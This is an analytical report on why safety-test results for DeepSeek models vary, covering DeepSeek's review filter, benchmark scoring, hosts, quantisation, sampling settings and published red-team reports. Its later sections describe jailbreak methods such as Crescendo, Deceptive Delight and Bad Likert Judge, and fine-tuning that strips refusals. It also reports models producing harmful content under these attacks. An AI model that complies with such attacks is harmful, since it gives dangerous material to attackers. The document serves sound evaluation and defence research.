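The filter's measured benefit also depends on how a test scores rejections. For a multilingual test, Guo and colleagues translated all the in-house questions into common languages and some of them into less common ones, for a total of 9,330 questions in 50 languages. A safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none. The filter raised R1's score from 74.2% to 85.9% of the possible points, and V3's from 75.3% to 86.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic, scored 88.3%.

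Under this scheme, a service that refused every question would score 80%. R1 scored about 86% with the filter and about 74% without it. The scores therefore reflect DeepSeek's view that a rejection is nearly as good as a safe answer. A tester who gave rejections only half the points would find a much smaller benefit from the filter.

The multilingual results suggest that the filter works beyond Chinese and English. Scoring R1's results on the original 1,120 questions the same way gives about 73.7% without the filter and 86.0% with it. That gain of roughly 12 points is close to the gain in 50 languages.

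### HarmBench and the other public benchmarks

DeepSeek also reported scores on six public safety benchmarks, where a higher score means a safer model. It gave separate figures with and without the filter for only one of them, HarmBench. For R1, it reported scores both with the model's reasoning included and with it hidden.

| Model on HarmBench | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
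| R1, reasoning hidden | 58.0 | 96.3 |
| R1, reasoning included | 35.0 | 89.3 |

Guo and colleagues counted every automatic refusal by a filter as a safe response on these benchmarks. This is reasonable for a test that measures only whether a user obtained harmful content, but it would give a perfect score to a filter that blocked everything. The HarmBench figures do not show how many of R1's 89.3 points came from blocked dialogues.

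Hiding R1's reasoning raised its unfiltered HarmBench score by 23 points, from 35.0 to 58.0. V3 scored 32 points higher than R1 with the reasoning included, but only nine points higher with it hidden, so most of the gap between the two models comes from R1's reasoning, which V3 does not produce. Jiang and colleagues found a difference of similar size on StrongREJECT when they counted unsafe reasoning as well as unsafe answers. On the other five benchmarks in DeepSeek's table, hiding the reasoning changed R1's score by at most 1.1 points.

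DeepSeek had tried to make R1's reasoning safe during training. It trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used that model to score R1's whole output, including the reasoning. The HarmBench result suggests that, after this training, there were still many cases in which R1 wrote something unsafe in its reasoning and then refused in its answer.

Hiding the reasoning still made a seven-point difference with the filter on, possibly because V3 reviews only the final answer. Guo and colleagues do not say what text V3 reviews, or whether GPT-4o judged R1's reasoning as well as its answers in the in-house and jailbreak tests. If it did, R1's higher unsafe rate on those tests could come partly from its reasoning.

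Other testers can create this difference without noticing. DeepSeek's API now returns the reasoning and the answer in separate fields, but testing software may combine them. Documentation hosted by DagsHub describes a testing tool that includes R1's reasoning in the output by default and has a setting to hide it. Two people testing the same model with this tool could report very different scores if only one of them hides the reasoning.

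#### Copyright prompts

DeepSeek offers another explanation for R1's low HarmBench score. The benchmark includes requests for copyrighted text, such as the lyrics of Louis Armstrong's "What a Wonderful World", and R1 often complies with them. Each such response lowers the score as much as instructions for a weapon would, though readers worried about weapons or cyberattacks may care little about song lyrics.

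Copyright is unlikely to explain the whole result. The judge marked 65% of the unfiltered responses unsafe, for a score of 35.0, so copyright requests would have to make up about two-thirds of the test to account for all the unsafe responses. According to Guo and colleagues, copyright is only one of four areas that HarmBench covers.

The filter's large effect also suggests that many of the blocked responses involved harms other than copyright violations. It raised R1's score by 54.3 points, even though none of the eleven review standards mentions copyright. V3 could still have applied the general standard on local laws to song lyrics. A score without the copyright requests would settle the question, but DeepSeek does not give one.

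#### The replaced judge

HarmBench's official method uses a judge based on Llama 2 13B. Guo and colleagues found its verdicts unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o. They used the new judge for all the models, so R1's scores with and without the filter are still comparable. The change matters only when someone compares R1's 35.0 with a score from a group that kept the original judge.

#### Scores taken from HELM

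DeepSeek copied the scores for four of the six benchmarks in April 2025 from HELM, a testing platform run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, rather than running those tests itself. *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced this set of tests because developers' safety evaluations, unlike their capability evaluations, largely lacked a common standard.

HELM probably did not run its safety tests through DeepSeek's service. In a separate HELM test on summarising call transcripts, Stanford CRFM ran V3 through Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. The safety tests may well have used the same host, but the call-transcript settings do not prove this, and they do not show how R1 was run. If the safety tests did use Together AI, DeepSeek's filter did not affect those four scores.

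HELM's file dates help identify the versions. The XSTest files for V3 date from 5 to 7 February 2025 and those for R1 from 7 to 10 February, before DeepSeek released V3-0324 in March. HELM ran R1 again with its reasoning hidden and finished on 13 February.

The mixture of sources makes DeepSeek's average scores misleading. The company reports an average of 95.0 for R1 with the filter and 85.9 without it, but it changed only the HarmBench score between the two calculations. DeepSeek measured the remaining benchmark, Do-Not-Answer, itself and gives a single score for each model. The 54.3-point drop on HarmBench therefore lowers the average by about nine points, which a reader could easily mistake for the filter's typical effect.

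The HELM scores also leave little room for differences between models, since every model in DeepSeek's table scored at least 92 on all four benchmarks. One benchmark, Anthropic Red Team, uses prompts from old conversations in which people tried to make Anthropic's models misbehave. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* marks the HELM version as saturated (scores are near the ceiling). R1's 96.2 on this benchmark is therefore consistent with its failure on most of DeepSeek's jailbreak prompts.

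### Whether the filter covers the API

Guo and colleagues describe the risk control system as part of DeepSeek's "official" services but don't say whether that means the app, the API or both. The omission matters because many researchers test through the API.

The API has had some kind of filter since before V3 and R1. In June 2024, DeepSeek's API documentation already listed "content_filter" as a reason a response might stop, meaning that a filter had caused the service to omit content. In December 2025, the filter appears to have stopped a request to translate subtitles. A user of the pyVideoTrans forum posted an error message showing that deepseek-chat had received 2,595 tokens (pieces of text) and returned none, with "content_filter" as the reason. This is a single anonymous report, but it suggests that the API could block a request before the model had written anything. The system in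 the R1 paper instead reviews a dialogue after the model has responded.

The English version of DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, as of 18 November 2026, describes two levels for the API's optional safety check, "safety_check". The high level applies "basic risk control", while the low level, which is the default, applies only "default checks". At the high level, the service also reports how many tokens the safety review used, which suggests a language model carries out the review, as V3 did in the original system. The Chinese version of the same page, as of 23 November, lists the "content_filter" stop reason but not the new setting.

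A researcher who leaves this setting alone is therefore testing a model with some filtering, but probably less than DeepSeek can provide. The results aren't directly comparable with the R1 paper's unfiltered tests, because they may include refusals by a filter. They also aren't directly comparable with its filtered tests, because the default checks may be weaker than the system that reduced R1's unsafe rate to 4.3%. Researchers who test through the API should report the safety_check level and count responses that ended with "content_filter" separately from the model's own refusals.

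Results for R1's filter also can't be applied to later releases without new tests, because both the models and the API's protections have changed since DeepSeek ran its comparisons. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak for V3.2 also worked unchanged on V4-Pro, but such a result is evidence about DeepSeek's filter only if the tester used DeepSeek's own service.

Outside researchers can check part of the original experiment. DeepSeek published the full review prompt and the weights of V3 and R1, so another group could generate responses with R1, send them to V3 for review and count how many unsafe answers V3 catches. The keyword step is harder to reproduce because the paper describes the list without printing it. A group that reviewed every dialogue instead would probably catch more unsafe answers than DeepSeek's system did, and would also reject more safe ones. *DeepSeek-R1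 Thoughtology* tested R1's weights but not the filter, so it cannot confirm the drop from 85.9% to 4.3%.

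## Effects of hosting providers, system prompts and sampling settings

Two people can test the same DeepSeek release without DeepSeek's filter and still test different systems, because whoever runs the weights chooses their precision, the text before the user's message, the sampling settings and the maximum reply length. Many testers leave these choices to a hosting company because the full models need expensive hardware. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, used eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre processors to run V4-Pro, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*.

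Testers depend on outside hosts most for older releases. When DeepSeek moved its API to V3.1 in August 2025, it emailed developers that it would retire its legacy models (*Important Update*, 2025). Someone who wants to compare R1 with a current release may therefore have to rent R1 from another company and use DeepSeek's API for the newer model. They can then mistake an effect of the host for a difference between the model versions.

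### Whether hosts run the published weights

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked 31 Llama endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced text that differed measurably from the output of Meta's published weights.

Their method requires no access to the host's machines. The researchers sent the same prompts to an endpoint and to a reference copy of the weights, for example asking for the continuation of a paragraph from Wikipedia. They collected an average of ten responses per prompt from each. To score how similar two responses to a prompt were, they counted the positions at which both had the same character. They then calculated a distance:

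D = S(reference, reference) + S(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × S(reference, endpoint)

Each S is the average similarity between two responses from the sources in brackets. If the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, the three averages differ only by chance, and D is close to zero. Gao and colleagues flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both a full-precision copy and a 16-bit copy. This rule made the test less sensitive, so it may have missed some altered endpoints.

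Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

This audit predates V3 and concerns the text that hosts return, not its safety. Gao and colleagues found that D was only a rough guide even to coding ability, explaining about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between hosts.

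#### Unofficial resellers of DeepSeek models

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, included DeepSeek in an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that do not disclose where they get their access. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three of them (labelled A, E and H), with eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints.

The researchers used LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Eleven endpoints (45.8%), including four of the six DeepSeek endpoints, matched a different model from the one being sold. Three more matched the right model poorly.

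| Reseller | Best match for "deepseek-chat" | Best match for "deepseek-reasoner" |
|---|---|---|
| A | V3-0324 | deepseek-chat |
| E | deepseek-chat | deepseek-reasoner |
| H | Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model | deepseek-chat |

A may have been selling an out-of-date version. Zhang and colleagues chose their models from usage rankings for November 2025, when deepseek-chat on DeepSeek's API referred to V3.2-Exp. The results for deepseek-reasoner are harder to interpret. Since V3.1, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner have been the non-thinking and thinking modes of one model, so A and H could have had the right weights but run them in non-thinking mode. Consistent with this, A's deepseek-reasoner scored 38.9 points below the official one on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

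LLMmap can be wrong, but it was right 96% of the time on endpoints the researchers set up themselves. A larger limitation is that they deliberately excluded companies that document how they serve a model, so the 45.8% figure is weak evidence about well-known hosts.

#### Established hosts

Established hosts of V4-Pro did much better in an August 2026 audit by Artificial Analysis (2026). The company ran the official weights at DeepSeek's recommended precision as a reference and compared it with each host's endpoint on three tests: using software tools, answering hard academic questions and recalling facts from long documents. Most V4-Pro endpoints matched the reference within the margin of error, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it.

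That finding concerns only capability. A host could add an instruction to refuse dangerous requests without affecting its score on physics questions. The result also may not carry over to other models, since some endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool test, compared with 37% for the reference. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reported that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts. It now publishes a checking tool, which it describes in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The tool's published results also concern capability.

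*Ventor-QTest* (2026) compared several hosted routes for DeepSeek with a trusted reference and reported differences that varied by route. Such differences don't necessarily mean that a host has cheated. *DiFR* (2025) found that the outputs of public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B diverged from a reference by varying amounts. Heavy quantisation could cause this, but so could a harmless difference in chat template formatting. *API-TAIL* (2026) also notes that honest hosts have no single standard way to run a model.

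Even a host that passes an audit may be substituting a different model for some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest host could recognise benchmark questions and answer them with the real model, or send only some requests to a cheaper one. API-TAIL is a method for detecting the second kind of substitution. When a host replaced 10% of its answers, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases, and it falsely flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time.

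Safety testers could afford to run checks like these. *Forty Questions* (2026) audited 104 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests for open models to various hosts. The audit put 96 questions with one-word answers to each endpoint four times, then compared the answers with profiles of 94 models and with answers from other hosts of the same model. It cost $7.20. A tester with enough hardware can run the model itself instead of using a host, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did with V4-Pro.

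### Whether the choice of host changes safety scores

Zhang and colleagues measured safety as well as identity. They applied four jailbreaks to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 50 from AdvBench, two public collections. They sent the resulting prompts to the official APIs and to the three resellers, and GPT-4o-mini rated how harmful each response was, with higher scores meaning more harmful.

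The largest gaps were for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On JailbreakBench, it scored 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through all three resellers when attacked with FlipAttack, a jailbreak that reverses the characters in a request. Lower scores are safer, so a researcher using a reseller would have reported a noticeably safer model.

Differences for deepseek-chat were smaller, and their direction depended on the attack. On JailbreakBench, resellers A and H returned more harmful content than DeepSeek's API under the Combination attack, but less under FlipAttack. No single correction could therefore convert a reseller's score into an official one. The experiment also can't show how much of the gap comes from the weights, because DeepSeek's API may apply a filter that a reseller's system lacks.

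H's deepseek-chat endpoint appeared to be Gemma 2 9B, yet its safety scores were fairly close to those of the official API. A plausible safety score therefore does not confirm that a host is running DeepSeek's model.

### Quantisation and refusals

Hosts quantise models to save money, and earlier studies have found conflicting effects on safety. According to the literature review in *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantisation usually weakens safety and the ability to follow instructions but can make a model refuse more often. In some of the studies it cites, moderate 4-bit quantisation preserved or improved trustworthiness.

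*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested several models, including a small one from DeepSeek, DeepSeek-7B. It left the weights unchanged and quantised the KV cache, where a model keeps intermediate results from the conversation to avoid recalculating them. The researchers sent each model 320 HarmBench prompts and counted refusals. The last column shows the share of prompts that DeepSeek-7B originally refused but complied with after quantisation.

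| Cache precision | Gemma-2-9B refusals | Llama-3.1-8B refusals | DeepSeek-7B refusals | DeepSeek-7B refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72.8% | 65.3% | 51.9% | – |
| 8 bits | 72.2% | 64.4% | 50.6% | 3.0% |
| 4 bits | 73.1% | 65.0% | 49.7% | 13.3% |
| 3 bits | 71.6% | 76.6% | 32.8% | 56.6% |
| 2 bits | 13.4% | 34.7% | 16.6% | 86.7% |

Quantizing the models to 8 bits hardly changed their refusal rates. At 3 bits, DeepSeek-7B refused far less, Gemma barely changed, and Llama refused more. Running both models in a comparison at 3 bits could therefore widen or reverse the gap between their refusal rates.

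The 4-bit row shows that a model's refusal rate can stay nearly the same while the requests it refuses change. DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points, from about 166 refusals to 159. But it complied with about 22 requests that it had previously refused, so it must also have refused about 15 that it had previously answered.

Results from 2-bit models need more caution. A model badly damaged by quantization may write nonsense instead of refusing, so fewer refusals don't always mean more usable harmful answers. Gao and colleagues saw a 4-bit Llama model write nonsense instead of refusing on some coding prompts.

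DeepSeek-7B is much smaller than V3 or R1, so these percentages can't be used to correct a score for either. A 4-bit model can also be the version the developer recommends. According to settings published by Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek's recommended version of V4-Pro stores a large part of the model (the "experts", only a few of which are used for each token) at 4 bits and the rest at 8. A 4-bit copy of V3-0324, by contrast, is a compressed version of what DeepSeek released. A safety report should state the precision of both the weights and the cache, and whether they match the developer's recommendation.

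### System prompts and chat templates

DeepSeek changed its advice on system prompts between R1 and R1-0528. In R1's model card, it told users to avoid a system prompt and put all instructions in the user's message, for benchmarking as well as ordinary use. Four months later, it wrote in R1-0528's card that the model now supported system prompts, according to the copy in NVIDIA's *deepseek r1 0528*.

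A tester who puts a safety instruction, such as "Refuse requests that could cause harm," in the system prompt of both models follows DeepSeek's advice for R1-0528 but goes against it for R1. If R1-0528 refuses more often, it might be because it follows system prompts more closely, and the difference could disappear without the instruction. The tester could instead put the instruction in the user's message for both models. To measure the effect of the instruction itself, she would need to run each model with and without it on the same requests.

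DeepSeek's own system prompts are short. For V3-0324, DeepSeek published the Chinese prompt that it used in its app and on its website. It identifies the assistant as DeepSeek Chat, created by DeepSeek, and gives the date. The prompt for R1-0528 is the same except for the model's name. Neither contains a rule about harmful requests, so the app's additional refusals, compared with the bare weights, are unlikely to come from these prompts and more likely to come from DeepSeek's filter.

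Hosts may also insert their own prompts. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the number of input tokens reported by nine OpenRouter endpoints with the number sent. Five endpoints reported extra tokens, which suggests that the host had added a hidden system prompt. *AgentProv* then applied the test from Gao and colleagues, which flagged all five as different from the reference. A tester could easily mistake such a result for evidence of a substitute model when the weights were correct and only the prompt had changed.

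Safety testers can use the token count to check for text added to their messages. If a tester sends a message of 50 tokens and the host bills for 250, the other 200 are unknown text that may include instructions about what to refuse. A smaller gap may come from the chat template, so the tester should first count the tokens with the template applied.

Prompt templates also changed between versions. To ensure that the original R1 reasoned before answering, users had to begin its output with a marker that opens the reasoning. This is no longer necessary with R1-0528, according to its model card. A host that omitted the marker for R1 might have returned some answers without reasoning. For V3.1's non-thinking mode, DeepSeek ends the prompt with a marker that closes the reasoning, so the model goes straight to its answer. Because R1's reasoning often contained harmful text that its answer left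 out, a mistake with these markers could change a safety score considerably.

### Temperature

Temperature affects how often a model gives an unlikely answer. The model assigns a score to every possible next token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If one token is r times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T.

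Suppose that a model's first token decides whether it refuses or complies, and that at a temperature of 1 it refuses nine times out of ten. The formula gives these chances of compliance at other temperatures:

| Temperature | One try | At least once in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 99.5% |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 3% |

A lower temperature doesn't always make a model look safer. If this model complied nine times out of ten at a temperature of 1, it would comply almost every time at 0.3. Across a mixed set of requests, such increases in compliance can partly cancel out the decreases, which may be why the average success rate changed little across most temperatures when Chouldechova and colleagues reran tests on Llama 2 13B Chat. The example is also simplified because one token decides the outcome, whereas a real model can begin to comply and then refuse.

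DeepSeek has recommended or used different temperatures for different releases.

| Release | Temperature | Where DeepSeek gives it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.5 to 0.7, ideally 0.6 | Advice to users, including for benchmarks |
| V3-0324 | 0.3 | Setting in the app and on the website |
| R1-0528 | 0.6 | Setting in the app and on the website |
| V4-Flash-0731 | 1.0, with a top-p of 0.95 | Setting for its coding-agent benchmarks |

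The temperature of 0.6 for R1-0528 comes from a copy of the model card hosted by FriendliAI. A tester comparing V3-0324 with R1-0528 could reasonably use the same temperature for both, which isolates the effect of the weights but departs from DeepSeek's setting for at least one model. She could also reasonably use 0.3 for V3-0324 and 0.6 for R1-0528, which reflects what users of the app experienced but mixes the effect of temperature with that of the weights. Running both designs would show whether the choice matters. According to NVIDIA's page for *DeepSeek-R1*, R1's card also advises users to run several tests and average the results.

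#### What the API does with the setting

The temperature in a tester's code may differ from the one that the model uses. DeepSeek noticed that many API users left the temperature at its default of 1.0, which it considered too high for V3-0324. It therefore converted the setting. For values from 0 to 1, a copy of the card titled *deepseek v3 0324* gives the formula

model temperature = 0.3 × API temperature.

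A request for temperature 1.0 therefore ran at 0.3, and a request for 0.7 ran at 0.21. Someone running the downloaded weights at a setting of 1.0 would have got 1.0. In the example above, 50 tries per request would have a 99.5% chance of finding a harmful answer at 1.0, but a 3% chance at 0.3.

According to DeepSeek's guide, setting the temperature or top-p for deepseek-reasoner caused no error but had no effect. The API had at one point rejected any request that included a temperature, as a user's error message in the forum thread *`deepseek-reasoner` fails in Cursor because of a temperature issue* shows, and DeepSeek changed this so that existing software would keep working. A paper that reports testing R1 "at temperature 0" through this endpoint therefore describes the requested setting, not how the model ran.

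Hosts also limit sampling settings. Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, caps the temperature at 1, according to AWS's *DeepSeek models* documentation, while another host, Atlas Cloud, accepts values up to 2. It may be impossible to repeat a high-temperature attack from one host on another.

Hosts can also misapply the thinking effort setting. Willison reported that Microsoft's Azure service once ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on outdated software that ignored the user's choice of reasoning effort and always used medium. Microsoft fixed the error after outside tests exposed a low score. DeepSeek V4 has three effort levels, so its hosts could make the same mistake, and a safety tester might not notice because she would have no expected score to compare with her own.

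### API names that refer to new models

DeepSeek has repeatedly changed the model behind the name deepseek-reasoner, as it has with deepseek-chat. The dates in its change log show how long each model was served under the name deepseek-reasoner.

| Model behind deepseek-reasoner | From | Days in use |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 128 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 85 |
| V3.1, thinking mode | 21 August 2025 | 32 |
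| V3.1-Terminus, thinking mode | 22 September 2025 | 7 |
| V3.2-Exp, thinking mode | 29 September 2025 | 63 |
| V3.2, thinking mode | 1 December 2025 | 144 |
| V4-Flash preview, thinking mode | 24 April 2026 | 91, until the planned withdrawal |

A test that ran throughout September 2025 would have combined results from three models under one name. A later attack could seem less effective than an earlier one because DeepSeek had replaced the model between runs. This risk is greater in longer projects, especially those in which people write jailbreaks by hand over several weeks.

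DeepSeek still changes which model a name refers to. It replaced the preview behind deepseek-v4-pro with the general release on 13 August 2026, and switched deepseek-flash from V4.1-Flash to V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October. Neither change required users to edit their code. DeepSeek also stops serving some models, such as V3.2-Speciale, a variant it offered at a temporary address until 15 December 2025.

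Other hosts can also change which weights a model name refers to, even when the name seems specific. Together AI's *DeepSeek-V3-0324 API* states that the company moved its "deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3" endpoint to the V3-0324 weights on 24 March 2025. A researcher who used the endpoint in February and again in April would have tested two versions and might have labelled both V3.

### How token limits cut off answers

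Reasoning models use tokens to reason before they answer. If the host allows 4,000 tokens and the model uses all of them on reasoning, the user receives no answer. If too few tokens remain for the full answer, it stops partway through, perhaps before the harmful details.

DeepSeek changed what the "max_tokens" setting covers for deepseek-reasoner. In early 2025, the setting limited only the final answer, according to a copy of DeepSeek's Chinese-language guide (2025). The default was 4,000 tokens and the maximum 8,000, and the model could use up to 32,000 more for its reasoning. In a later version of the guide, the setting covers the reasoning and the answer together, with a default of 32,000 and a maximum of 64,000. A script that set the limit to 4,000 would have allowed a full answer under the early rule but might have returned no answer under the later one, because the reasoning could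 use up all 4,000 tokens.

Other hosts set their own token limits. AWS advises Bedrock users to request at most 8,192 tokens from DeepSeek models because it finds that quality drops significantly beyond that point, although the service accepts up to 32,768. A tester who followed this advice would cut off some long reasoning that DeepSeek's API would have completed.

Measurements of how hosting providers affect test results concern capability. Artificial Analysis found that, for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest output limits got at most half the reference score on hard academic questions. The lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b generated about half as many tokens as the reference.

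In a safety test, the effect depends on how the judge treats a missing answer. Suppose that a model would comply with 60% of harmful goals, and that a token limit removes 30% of its answers at random:

- If the judge counts a missing answer as safe, the attack success rate is 42%.
- If a keyword judge counts it as a success, the rate is 72%.
- If the tester leaves out the missing answers, the rate is 60%, which is correct.

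Leaving out responses cut off by the token limit works only if they are a random sample. Detailed instructions for a crime may take more tokens than a refusal. If so, the limit removes more harmful answers than safe ones, and the remaining responses make the model look too safe. Another problem arises if the judge reads the model's reasoning, because harmful material may already be there when the output stops. Testers can avoid most of these errors by raising the limit, rerunning any response that reached it and reporting how many still reach it.

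### Two testers with the same settings

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, each test the safety of V3-0324 in June 2025. They use the same 100 harmful requests, 50 tries per request and the same judge. Both set the temperature to 0.7, send no system prompt and leave the token limit at its default.

Ana uses deepseek-chat on DeepSeek's API, which at that time refers to V3-0324. Ben rents the model from Atlas Cloud, under the name "deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324". In its documentation, Atlas Cloud's *DeepSeek V3 0324* lists a default limit of 1,024 tokens. If Atlas Cloud passes his temperature to the model unchanged, the two systems differ as follows:

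| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in the code | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Temperature of the model | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| Token limit | DeepSeek's default | 1,024 |
| Filter | DeepSeek's default checks | Any that Atlas Cloud adds |
| System prompt | None from Ana | None from Ben, but possibly one from the host |

If the model would refuse a request nine times out of ten at a temperature of 1, Ben has an 88% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in 50 tries, while Ana has about a 0.1% chance. Ben's token limit lowers his attack success rate if it cuts off long answers before the judge can recognise them as harmful. Both researchers could describe their code accurately and still report very different attack success rates for what look like identical settings.

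Ana and Ben run their scripts again in October 2025. Ana's requests now go to V3.2-Exp, because DeepSeek has changed the model behind deepseek-chat three times since June. Ben's still go to V3-0324 if Atlas Cloud has kept the same weights under the model name he uses. If Ana labels her new results V3-0324, she will report a change in the model that Ben does not find.

To test the same system in June, Ben could set his temperature to 0.21 and both could choose the same high token limit. They could also compare the input token counts each host reports to look for a hidden prompt. DeepSeek's default checks would still affect Ana's results, so they would be surest of testing the same system if they both used one host or ran the weights themselves.

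## Red-team reports on single versions

In order of release, the best-known attack results for DeepSeek's models seem to show a large improvement in safety followed by a sharp decline. In January 2025, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that attacks on R1 succeeded for 100% of harmful goals. Promptfoo, which makes AI testing software, gives R1-0528 an average pass rate of 40.4% in its *DeepSeek R1 (May 28th Update) Security Report* (2025), so the model failed about 60% of the tests. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for new jailbreaks, lists V3.1's risk as 25.1% on its scoreboard. In May 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported attack success rates of 98% to 100% against V4-Pro in its *Security Stress Test*.

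These figures come from different attacks on different sets of prompts, so they don't form a trend. Two other widely read reports from early 2025 mainly concern distilled models: *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and *Illusory Safety*, a FAR.AI study by Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025).

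| Report | Model tested | Access | Prompts | Attack | Settings | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025 | R1 | Not stated | 50 from HarmBench | Automated search for a jailbreak | Temperature 0 | Automatic, with human checks | 100% of goals |
| Unit 42, January 2025 | A large distilled model, not named | Not stated | Seven scenarios | Three multi-turn jailbreaks | Not stated | Apparently the researchers | All three worked; no rate given |
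| Murphy and colleagues, February 2025 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Fine-tuned weights | StrongREJECT | Fine-tuning combined with a jailbreak | Not stated | StrongREJECT's model judge | Harmfulness score above 80% |
| Promptfoo, 2025 | R1-0528 | Not stated | Over 1,600 in 39 categories | Generated prompts and jailbreaks | Not stated | Not stated | 40.4% average pass rate |
| 0DIN, 2025 | R1 | Not stated | About 539 | Jailbreaks found by researchers | Not stated | Automated scoring | 68.8% risk |
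| 0DIN, 2025 | V3.1 | Not stated | About 538 | Jailbreaks found by researchers | Not stated | Automated scoring | 25.1% risk |
| *Security Stress Test*, May 2026 | V4-Pro, preview | DeepSeek's API | Number not stated | Three jailbreak methods | Not stated | Not stated | 98–100%; every direct request refused |

Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Promptfoo and 0DIN all sell security products. Cisco used a method similar to the one in its AI Defense product and advised companies to buy third-party protection. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 promoted the company's services in the article that reported its results. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek, according to the *Promptfoo* software notes in idvorkin-ai-tools. These interests don't make the results wrong, but alarming findings help sell the products, so the missing details matter more.

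### Cisco's 100% for R1

Cisco drew 50 goals at random from the 400 in HarmBench and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each. A goal counted as achieved if the program found a prompt that worked. Software detected refusals, and people checked the successful jailbreaks. The test cost less than $50.

Cisco does not say how many prompts the program could try per goal, so the 100% means only that it succeeded at least once on every goal. With only 50 goals, the true rate could be as low as about 93%. DeepSeek's own HarmBench tests of R1 imply unsafe rates from about 4% to 65%, depending on the filter and whether the score included the reasoning.

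Cisco set the temperature to 0 to make the results reproducible. However, DeepSeek's API began ignoring this setting for R1 at some point, and Cisco does not say how it accessed the model, so it is unclear whether the model ran at 0.

The press then changed the description of the tested system. Dyos (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that "the company's chatbot" had big holes in its safeguards. Cisco never claimed to have tested DeepSeek's chatbot, which includes the risk control system. Dyos also described the 50 harmful goals as 50 common jailbreak prompts, although the program had to search for the jailbreaks.

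OpenAI's o1-preview produced harmful responses 26% of the time. Cisco tested both it and R1, so this comparison is stronger than one between separate reports. But Cisco credits o1's "model guardrails" with blocking attacks, and these may include filters outside the model's weights. Cisco also suggests that DeepSeek's inexpensive training methods may have weakened R1's safety, but its report doesn't include a DeepSeek model trained another way, which would be needed to test that idea.

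### Distilled models reported as R1

Unit 42 tested an unnamed distilled model, which it described as one of the largest and most popular. Its researchers used three methods that spread an attack over several messages. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with a harmless question and gradually moves towards the forbidden topic. In Deceptive Delight, the attacker hides an unsafe topic among harmless ones in a story. In Bad Likert Judge, the attacker asks the model to rate answers for harmfulness and then to write examples that match the ratings.

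All three methods produced harmful material, including code for cyberattacks. The model had refused a plain request for a phishing email. Some of its first answers under attack were too general to be useful, but the researchers kept asking until they got details, which shows that a persistent user could get harmful answers from that model. Unit 42 calls the bypass rates high but gives no numbers, so nobody can compare them with a later model's.

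Unit 42 wrote that it had no reason to believe the web-hosted versions would respond differently. They might, because a distilled model starts from another company's weights and DeepSeek's official services add a filter. Unit 42's methods might still have worked on the official service, but its experiment cannot show this.

Murphy and colleagues clearly identify their model as R1-Distill-Llama-70B. They fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples, half of them harmful, and added a jailbreak phrase to the prompts in training and testing. Before fine-tuning, the model refused almost every StrongREJECT request. Afterwards, its harmfulness score was above 80%. That score reflects how specific and convincing the answers are as well as whether the model refuses, so it is not an attack success rate.

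The same kind of attack also raised the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro above 80%, so the result is more informative about models that outsiders can fine-tune than about DeepSeek's training. It matters for every open-weight release, because a new version that refuses more often may offer little extra protection against someone willing to retrain it. The result is of little use for tracking refusals across versions, since the researchers had deliberately removed them.

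Murphy and colleagues also show why a higher score can be misleading. Another fine-tuned copy of the distilled model scored over 93%, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse, so an attacker would probably prefer the copy with the lower score.

The study's title refers to red teaming "DeepSeek R1", and according to its summary, R1's guardrails can be stripped, so a reader could mistake the 80% figure for a result on the full model. Murphy and colleagues tested the full R1 only with jailbreak prompts, not with fine-tuning. In those tests, R1 seemed somewhat less robust than the other companies' models, though the differences varied a lot between jailbreaks.

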